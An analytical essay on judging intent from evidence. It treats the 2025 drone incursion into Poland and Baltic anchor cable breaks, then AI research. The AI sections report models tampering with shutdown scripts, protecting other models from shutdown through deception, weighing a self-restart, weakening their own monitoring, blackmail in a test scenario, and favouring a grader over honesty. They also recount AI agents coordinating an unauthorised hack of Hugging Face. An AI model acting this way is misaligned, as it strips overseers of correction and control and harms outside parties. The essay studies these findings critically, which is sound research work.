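On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, at least 19 drones entered Poland. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it wasn't. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned its neighbours.

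Polish military prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026. PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026) reports that the prosecutors traced the launches to mobile platforms in three Russian regions and in occupied Ukraine, but could not establish who had steered the drones or ordered them into Poland. This does not show that the drones entered Poland by accident, because the prosecutors have no access to Russian military orders and would probably have failed to find such an order even if it existed.

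People who see a plan point to the number of drones. If drones stray rarely and independently, 19 in one night is practically impossible. But jamming can misdirect many drones at once, so the number rules out a run of separate mistakes but not a single shared cause. Comparing that night with others when jamming was equally heavy would be a better test. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, argued that the drones had no need to fly this route to reach Ukraine. His argument is stronger if they were following their programmed course, which the other side denies.

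h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026) adds that some of the drones carried Polish SIM cards. The cards might have let them use Polish mobile networks to navigate or send back data, which would suggest preparation for flying over Poland. But Polish cards can also work abroad, so it would help to know whether drones that came down in Ukraine carried them too. The investigators have not disclosed whether someone stole the cards or bought them illegally.

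Most of the drones were unarmed decoys. Decoys would be a good way to test Polish defences without killing anyone, but Russia also uses them in ordinary raids to distract Ukrainian defences. Some of the debris lay nearly 300 km from the eastern border. A drone sent on purpose could have flown that far, and so could one that lost its satellite signal and held its heading until it ran out of fuel. As with flight 007, the shape of the route would be better evidence than its length, since jamming would be unlikely to explain repeated turns towards airfields. Prosecutors have classified most of the file, including their reasons for closing the case.

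According to PCh24.pl, a Polish or allied F-16 fired a missile at a drone, and the missile hit a house in the village of Wyryki. Early reports had blamed the damage on a drone's explosives. Anyone who had taken the damage as a sign of Russian intent should have become less confident once the missile was reported as the cause.

Russia's later conduct is mixed evidence. It offered to discuss the incident with Poland, as one might expect after a mistake, but such an offer is easy to make. On 19 September Estonia said that three Russian fighters had spent about 12 minutes in its airspace, which Russia denied. If Estonia was right, it is more believable that Russia was deliberately testing NATO's reactions over Poland, but the Estonian incident doesn't show who directed the drones into Poland.

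The public evidence makes a deliberate test plausible but does not establish it. Most of the same facts also fit a third explanation, that Russian planners may have sent drones close to the border without aiming at Poland and without much caring if some crossed. NATO could act without deciding between these explanations. Within days it launched Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen its eastern defences, which is useful against stray drones as well as hostile ones.

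### Anchors and cables in the Baltic

In October 2023 an anchor damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and several ships have since damaged cables in the Baltic. Many of the incidents involved ships linked to Russia, and the damage hurt countries that support Ukraine, so people understandably suspected a campaign.

Worn-out ships are another possible explanation. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, describes Russia's "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing vessels with obscure owners, which carry oil and other goods under sanctions. More ships in poor condition would mean more anchor accidents, even if nobody ordered sabotage. Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents and that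 the Kremlin had not directed them. They may have secret intelligence to support this, but they may also welcome an explanation that spares them a confrontation.

Individual cases have ended differently. According to *Приговор по делу Fitburg показал, почему каждый обрыв кабеля в Балтике вызывает* (Савенко, 2026), Swedish prosecutors attributed one cable break in early 2025, involving a ship called the Vezhen, to weather, faulty equipment and the crew's conduct. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages and the Outcomes of Their* (Mok, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hong Kong dropped its charges against the captain of the Newnew Polar Bear, the ship alleged to have damaged Balticconnector. Neither bringing the charges nor dropping them shows whether the damage was deliberate.

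Finnish courts have examined two ships in more detail. The facts about the second come mainly from Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026).

| | Eagle S, 25 December 2024 | Fitburg, 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor equipment** | In poor condition, according to the charge | Locking mechanism worked |
| **How the anchor went down** | Possibly by accident | Prosecutors did not claim that the captain ordered it |
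| **After Finland contacted the ship** | Crew falsely said both anchors were up, then dragged one for over three hours | Dragging went on for about two hours |
| **Damage** | Several cables, four of them after the call | Two telecommunications cables |
| **Legal position** | Appeal court revived the case in August 2026 | Court convicted the captain and bosun in November 2026 |

According to Tuomioistuimet, the Finnish courts' website, nobody in the Eagle S case alleged that the officers had damaged the cables on purpose. The charge was that they knew the anchor equipment was in bad condition and deliberately neglected their duties. The appeal court accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, but held that what the crew did after the call was not accidental.

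The false answer is still ambiguous. A crew covering up an attack would say the anchors were secure, but so might a crew that feared blame or hadn't bothered to look. The 90 km that followed make the innocent explanations less plausible, because by then the crew had a specific reason to check.

The Fitburg is harder to explain as a mishap. Its anchor was up when it left St Petersburg the day before, and the anchor and chain scraped along the seabed for about 130 km. Perälä (2026) reports in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* that the mark on the seabed followed the ship's course and reached back to the edge of Russian waters. The captain's lawyers said the dragging anchor was a complete surprise, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Suomenlahden merikaapelivaurioista syytetyn kapteenin puolustus* (2026).

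The court decided that both men must have known that the anchor was down. It also found that the act was meant to do society as much harm as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage. The finding about knowledge seems well supported, at least from the moment Finland called. The finding about purpose goes much further. Published accounts of the judgment differ on how the anchor got into the water: Demokraatti says that someone lowered it, while Perälä says that it either fell or was lowered. Any ship leaving the Gulf of Finland has to cross the cables between Finland and Estonia, so the fact that the anchor crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline is weaker evidence of careful targeting than it sounds.

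Suppose, using invented figures, that someone lowers the anchor on purpose in one such incident in 20, so the odds start at 1 to 19. Suppose also that a working lock is four times as likely in those cases as in accidents, and that two more hours of dragging after a warning are five times as likely. If the two facts are independent, the odds become 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. That would easily justify sending a patrol ship, but it is far below Blackstone's 91% for a conviction. The real court had much more evidence, and its verdict may prove right. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports that the captain will appeal.

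Even if the conviction stands, it will show only what two sailors intended. Савенко points out that neither the captain's nationality nor the port of departure can show who ordered the act. HeR also notes that the court's public statement establishes no role for the Russian state. Messages from shore or unexplained payments to the crew would be much better evidence of such a role.

In the meantime, any ship that seems to be dragging its anchor is worth calling promptly, whatever the explanation. The call takes almost no effort and can save cables if the crew responds. It also gives investigators better evidence, because the crew can't say afterwards that they didn't know.

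## Attributing goals to a single AI system

Unlike the court that judged the Fitburg's crew, researchers who study an AI model can rerun an incident. They can put the model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions, and count how often its behaviour changes. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. This evidence has settled some arguments about what models are trying to do, though fewer than one might hope.

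These arguments concern language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer written requests. Given access to a computer, they can also type commands, read the results and continue until a job is finished.

### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested what models do when someone is about to switch off their machine in the middle of a task. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for Palisade Research, a non-profit.

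BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published an account by a participant who repeated part of the experiment. The model has to solve a few arithmetic problems, typing a command to get each one, and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, the model gets a warning that its next request will shut the machine down. It can comply by making the request, in which case it never finishes, or it can tamper with the shutdown script and continue the arithmetic. The experimenters count a run as resistance only if the model has interfered with the shutdown.

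Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The rate depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the instructions. In the worst case it was 97%, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

One version of the instructions asked the model to "please" allow the shutdown even if it had not finished, but OpenAI's o4-mini still resisted in 23.4% of runs. A stricter version, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, capitalised "YOU MUST" and gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Stricter wording reduced resistance but often did not end it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after one attempt to clarify the instruction and in 2% under the strictest wording.

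Models were also consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. The system prompt is a separate text where developers usually put their standing instructions, and models are supposed to treat it as more authoritative than a user's message. If the models were carefully working out whose instructions ranked highest, one would expect them to obey more often when the instruction was there. Perhaps they simply gave more weight to the message that contained the task.

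*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that none of the tasks involved serious harm. This is a fair point about how common the behaviour was, but it is less reassuring about Grok 4 itself.

### What the reasoning showed

In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read what the model wrote just after the shutdown warning. Whenever the model had been told in advance to allow a shutdown and did not comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress.

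They suspected that the instructions were unclear. The user had asked the model to do the arithmetic and to accept a shutdown, without saying which mattered more. So they varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
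| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda defined compliance more strictly than Palisade did. They counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

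The last row is the most informative, because Gemini never resisted once it had submitted its answers. A model that wanted to stay switched on would still have had a reason to resist at that point, while one that wanted only to finish would not. Kenton and colleagues' mouse experiment separates ends from means in the same way, by giving out the cheese wherever the mouse ends up. The fourth row also suggests that Gemini wanted only to finish, since the threat of replacement made no difference.

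A model's written reasoning can mislead, as officials' minutes can. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda used it to make a prediction and then tested that prediction against the model's behaviour, which is a good way to treat such evidence.

The reasoning also suggested that Gemini might have taken the shutdown message as part of the challenge. This possibility came up in a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it failed to comply after a warning. Similarly, a player in an escape room who hears that touching the key will end the game may well assume that the puzzle is to find a way around this rule. A model that interprets the test this way is pursuing a goal, but it wrongly believes that the experimenter wants it to do so.

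### Finishing the task or staying switched on

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, each of which complied in all 500 runs. The participant at BlueDot Impact found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with wording based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

A model that never resists in 100 runs may still resist on rare occasions. One that resists 2% of the time, like Grok 4 under the strictest wording, has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never resisting in 100 runs. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3%.

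While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were preparing their write-up, Palisade published a follow-up reporting that clearer instructions had not completely ended the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wordings in their set-up and found them less effective than their own. Palisade's researchers later replied that even giving shutdown priority over all other instructions had not eliminated resistance in every model they tried. These results gave both sides some support. They showed that two instructions that look equally clear to a person can affect a model quite differently, and that nobody could say in advance which wording would be clear enough.

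The two sides largely agree on the motive. Palisade's researchers had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they think something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the resistance. So the argument was more about which purpose explains the behaviour than about whether one does. The models could still have a mild preference for staying switched on that clear instructions always outweigh, but neither set of experiments gives much reason to think they do.

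This agreement doesn't remove the worry that led people to run the experiments. A model can finish almost any task more easily if it stays switched on, so it can resist shutdown without caring about its own existence. It needs only a task and enough skill to notice obstacles. An instruction about shutdown covers only shutdown, and the same model may treat another safeguard that nobody thought to mention as an obstacle. A more hopeful reply is that if plain instructions can reliably override a task, people can also use them to set general limits. The experiments support this only for the models that complied every time, and only in one narrow setting.

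How hard researchers looked for the behaviour also matters. If they try enough scenarios and instructions, they will eventually find a scenario in which a model does something alarming and an instruction that stops it. Palisade's team say they found the resistance on about their second attempt, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

### Later models

Newer models still interfere with shutdowns. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, published a safety assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails, and that the researchers stressed these were scripted tests and not live use. If "without added guardrails" means that nobody had told the model to prioritise shutdown, the result is roughly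 what one would expect from the earlier experiments.

In another experiment, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. According to Fortune (2026), all seven, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted to protect the other model, and the researchers described behaviour that included deception and disabling the shutdown. Protecting the other model meant defying the task, so this result is harder to explain by a drive to finish tasks. The models might have been pursuing a goal of their own, or continuing a familiar kind of story about machines that protect each other. A useful check would be to replace the other model with something dull, such as an old spreadsheet, and see whether the models protect that as well.

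*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a model doing ordinary work as a researcher's assistant inside OpenAI. The model read in a chat that a system update would shut down the running copy. It considered arranging for an outside process to restart it, but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

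A conscientious employee might do most of this before an office move. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behaviour misaligned (contrary to what people intended), but thought planning for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. Everything the model did helped the researcher's work continue, and most of it also kept the model running. To find out which was the goal, OpenAI could tell a model in the same position that a colleague will take over with its notes. If its only goal is to get the work done, it should write good notes and leave the restart alone.

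In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the agents had been too persistent in carrying out their instructions or had been trying to evade oversight.

### The comparison with talking apes

Before most of these results, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had warned against reading too much into such behaviour. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

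The best-known pupil was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. On first seeing a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers were delighted, but she may just have signed "water" and then "bird", since both were in front of her. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longest "sentences", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange, with little or no grammar. The rule "keep signing until the food arrives" explained Nim's behaviour about as well as language did.

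Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has made similar mistakes. The first of their four complaints is that researchers rely on anecdotes. For example, many people have heard that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a test meant to keep out machines, but fewer know that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

The second complaint is that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one study of models that cheated at chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such moves could also be bad play. The same study found that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous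 questions, and it did, but they had not ruled out that the model was just following instructions.

Third, researchers seldom specify what would count as scheming. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues think that a model with conflicting instructions about finishing a task and shutting down may be in much the same position, although the scenario is more frightening.

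Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which presuppose the intentions that researchers are trying to detect. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence offstage.

The dessert comparison is a good argument against some studies, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results fit it, but it doesn't explain everything that happened in Palisade's test. A model that merely wavers would sometimes accept the shutdown and sometimes ask for more time. Finding a script, working out what it does and changing it takes several steps that all lead to the same result, which is harder to explain as indecision.

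Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. They readily accept the objection that AI models, unlike apes, improve from one year to the next, and that waiting for perfect controls can make a study obsolete. Another objection is that models' written reasoning reveals scheming. They reply that this reasoning is suggestive but may not show what produced the behaviour.

Another objection is that scheming could be so harmful that people should accept weak evidence of it. They answer that the stakes should not affect how the evidence is assessed. This seems right, and it still allows for caution. An official can send a patrol ship to a suspicious vessel while thinking an accident is more likely.

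They are less convincing on whether a model that can scheme is dangerous if it has no inclination to. They argue that a fully compliant model poses a different order of risk because people can tell it what to do. But people can tell it to do harm, and Palisade found models that were not fully compliant.

The research has also improved on some of these points. When Summerfield and colleagues wrote, none of the main studies they discussed seemed to have been peer-reviewed. Palisade's study has since been published in a journal, and it uses more than 100,000 trials rather than a few striking transcripts.

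One experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that models resist shutdown only to finish a task. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models in a fictional office where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Most still resorted to blackmail in a version that gave them no goal and described the replacement as having the same aims. Summerfield and colleagues had criticised the original scenario for closing off other options and putting strong pressure on the model. That criticism also applies to this version, and Anthropic could not say how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

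### Consistent and random errors

All of these studies start with an act that looks purposeful and look for the purpose behind it. One can also start with all of a model's mistakes and ask how many of them point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this using a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

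Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10 and three models answer it many times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that measures the distance between sets of probabilities instead of between numbers.

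The researchers tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This could be because hard questions produce both long reasoning and scattered answers, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

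The effect of size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less certainly, more random on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

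Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If the third model in the table averages nine answers at a time, its variance falls from 9 to 1, but its squared bias stays at 9.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the evidence on model size was mixed at best. RobertM also called the word "incoherent" misleading, because a model that rarely errs would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. RobertM added that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability rather than the pursuit of a wrong answer, as when a child always forgets to carry the one.

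Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for a sloppy accompanying blog post but defended the paper itself. He argued that the finding about length was very robust and that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors less random. He also thought random failures would be easier to live with, because a model's bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across many copies.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a further explanation for the result about length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer look plausible. The scatter would then come from the nature of the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines errors with different causes and remedies.

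The shutdown experiments reveal a more serious problem with using this measure to detect goals. Suppose a model should never interfere with a shutdown but does so in a share r of its runs. If interfering counts as 1 and complying as 0, the squared bias is r², the variance is r(1 − r) and the total error is r, so the error-incoherence is always 1 − r. It is 0.03 for a model that resists in 97% of runs and 0.98 for one that resists in 2%. Yet whenever the second model resists, it may find the script, alter it and finish its sums just as methodically as the first. The measure shows how often a model does the same thing when it starts again, but not how purposeful it is within a single run. A reply on the paper's behalf accepted this distinction and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency".

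Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they make an important exception for cases where training rewards something other than what the developers intended. They worry that consistent error could come to dominate in those cases as models improve.

### What a model believes about its grader

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, observers can't tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

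In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and guides describing the preferences of graders and other authorities, because a model that is simply told its grader prefers something unusual often recognises this as a test and answers accordingly. The documents described only these preferences and never how an AI model behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

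They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs. The measure is

rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they used log-odds in place of simple rates, so that rates close to 0% or 100% would not hide a change.)

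The conflict between authorities was essential. In an early trial without it, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Setting the authorities against each other prevented this kind of inference. When Højmark and colleagues tested the final method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it usually identified the right authority. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

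They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The models' preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, which one would expect to widen all the gaps.

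The most striking test involved honesty. The model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high at the early stage and about 68 times as high at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

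This is good evidence for a purposive explanation. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks, or of keeping promises, would have behaved much the same in both columns. The late version changed its behaviour to suit what it believed about the grader, as Kenton and colleagues' mouse does when it learns that the cheese has moved. The experiment also meets several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since it has a stated hypothesis, a comparison and a mechanical explanation that the results could have supported instead.

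The method also gave sensible results on models trained elsewhere. Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the trend was weaker on some tasks than on others. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

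The experiment also doesn't show why the late version sided with the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim from further training. Both would look the same while a grader is present. An experimenter could try to distinguish these motives by training the model to believe that a grader was still scoring its work but that the scores no longer affected anything. A model that wanted approval for its own sake should still try to please the grader, while one that sought approval only to protect another aim would no longer have a reason to.

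## Attributing a shared plan to many AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely because of what they believed about a grader. Each agent was a copy of a language model working autonomously. OpenAI had launched them to measure their hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they worked together for several days.

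Explanations of the attack changed twice in six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), blamed an unknown attacker using an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and thought that some of the activity was a decoy. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the exercises.

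On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller account alongside METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff conducted the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers, and that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how their work would be scored.

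The apparent decoys may also have been misread. METR found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people. Many agents were looking around for anything useful, which could look like a diversion to anyone who assumed there was a single attacker.

### How far the agents coordinated

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, gave each other assignments, and often waited when another agent asked them to. People had earlier debated whether an OpenAI agent's notes about escaping its constraints were routine record-keeping or help meant for other agents. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* describes the routine explanation as more likely. In July, however, many of the messages were addressed to other agents by name.

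Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that could help only the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would be unlikely to do. But many of them thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they hadn't earned. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Because these agents thought they had little to lose, their sacrifices are weaker evidence of devotion to the group than they seem.

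METR concluded that one agent was not a main coordinator of the attack, although it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when the attack took off and other coordinators became more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it, but with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.

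Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, and copies that face similar problems and read the same messages will often reach the same conclusion. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' simulated officials moved together because they all followed one rule. The high rate of joining is therefore weaker evidence of orders or a prior agreement than it would be in a human crowd.

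The 90% figure also leaves out most of the agents in the tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 that exchanged messages made up 6%. Most of the rest probably never came across the messages, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had.

### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's makers mistakenly included exercises that are impossible to solve in the intended way, because they can't always tell in advance whether a flaw in a program is usable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

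This counts against the explanation that the agents had a standing wish to attack Hugging Face, since an agent could have had that wish whatever exercise it was given. It is consistent with agents getting stuck and looking for another way to pass. But agents with solvable exercises may also have finished sooner and had less time to get involved, which would explain some of the difference.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they already knew, and the attack did not improve their scores.

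Anyone who judged the agents' goal by the result might decide that they had none. Their behaviour makes much more sense given what they believed, just as Khrushchev's secret deployment of missiles to Cuba does once we know he had been told that palm trees would hide them.

METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main reasons it found were:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
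|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had more than three reasons each on average, so any one reason is weak evidence of why an agent acted. When METR picked one main reason for each agent, the reason was to understand the scorer for about 60% of them and to find solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully.

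The order of events is better evidence. The agents knew how to work out the answers by 9 July, and the attack began to grow quickly two days later. If they had wanted only answers, most of them would have had little reason to join. Researchers used the same test in the shutdown experiments when they checked whether a model stopped resisting once it had finished its task. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the attack, but it accepts that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct answer.

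Even so, many agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face could help them pass the exercise. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. Their goal was definite, but the attack was often a speculative way of pursuing it.

### Whether they knew it was wrong

METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, so they can't be excused as having misunderstood the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another gave its reasons for continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

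A few agents refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Such objections rarely stopped the attack itself. METR searched its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it had no permission to harm the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. The second agent had no right to attack Hugging Face either.

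As with the Fitburg's crew, the agents' knowledge is easier to establish than their purpose. There is strong evidence that many agents knew they were exceeding their task, but hardly any that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. One agent could have shut down or deleted some of the company's machines but held back because of the ethical risks. Most agents seem to have been willing to accept damage to the company as a side effect.

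### Whose plan it was

Parts of a purposive explanation still hold. Individual agents acted to pass their exercises. Hundreds also shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and worked on it for more than a day before the attack. The attack grew out of that project once an agent found a way in. It was planned in the sense that agents discussed it, divided up the work and carried it out deliberately.

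There is no good evidence for a master plan made at the outset or for a single commander. The collective's procedures also probably didn't work well enough to make it an agent by List and Pettit's standard. The agents developed conventions for pausing and vetoing work, and sometimes followed them well. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead, and another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. The agents look more like Allison's loose alliance, with an unusually strong common interest.

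OpenAI says no human directed the attack, and METR found nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible exercises or let the agents contact each other. It therefore created the opportunity by accident, though it had some warning.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using unauthorised messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of the messages. Information held within the organisation seems not to have reached the people who needed it.

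### How good the evidence is

Much of this depends on the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. This reasoning has one advantage over officials' minutes, because the agents don't seem to have written it for the audience they wanted to fool. They took great interest in falsifying the record of their actions for the scorer, but METR found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning. That makes it more believable that the reasoning was frank, though an agent may still give a reason that did not cause its action.

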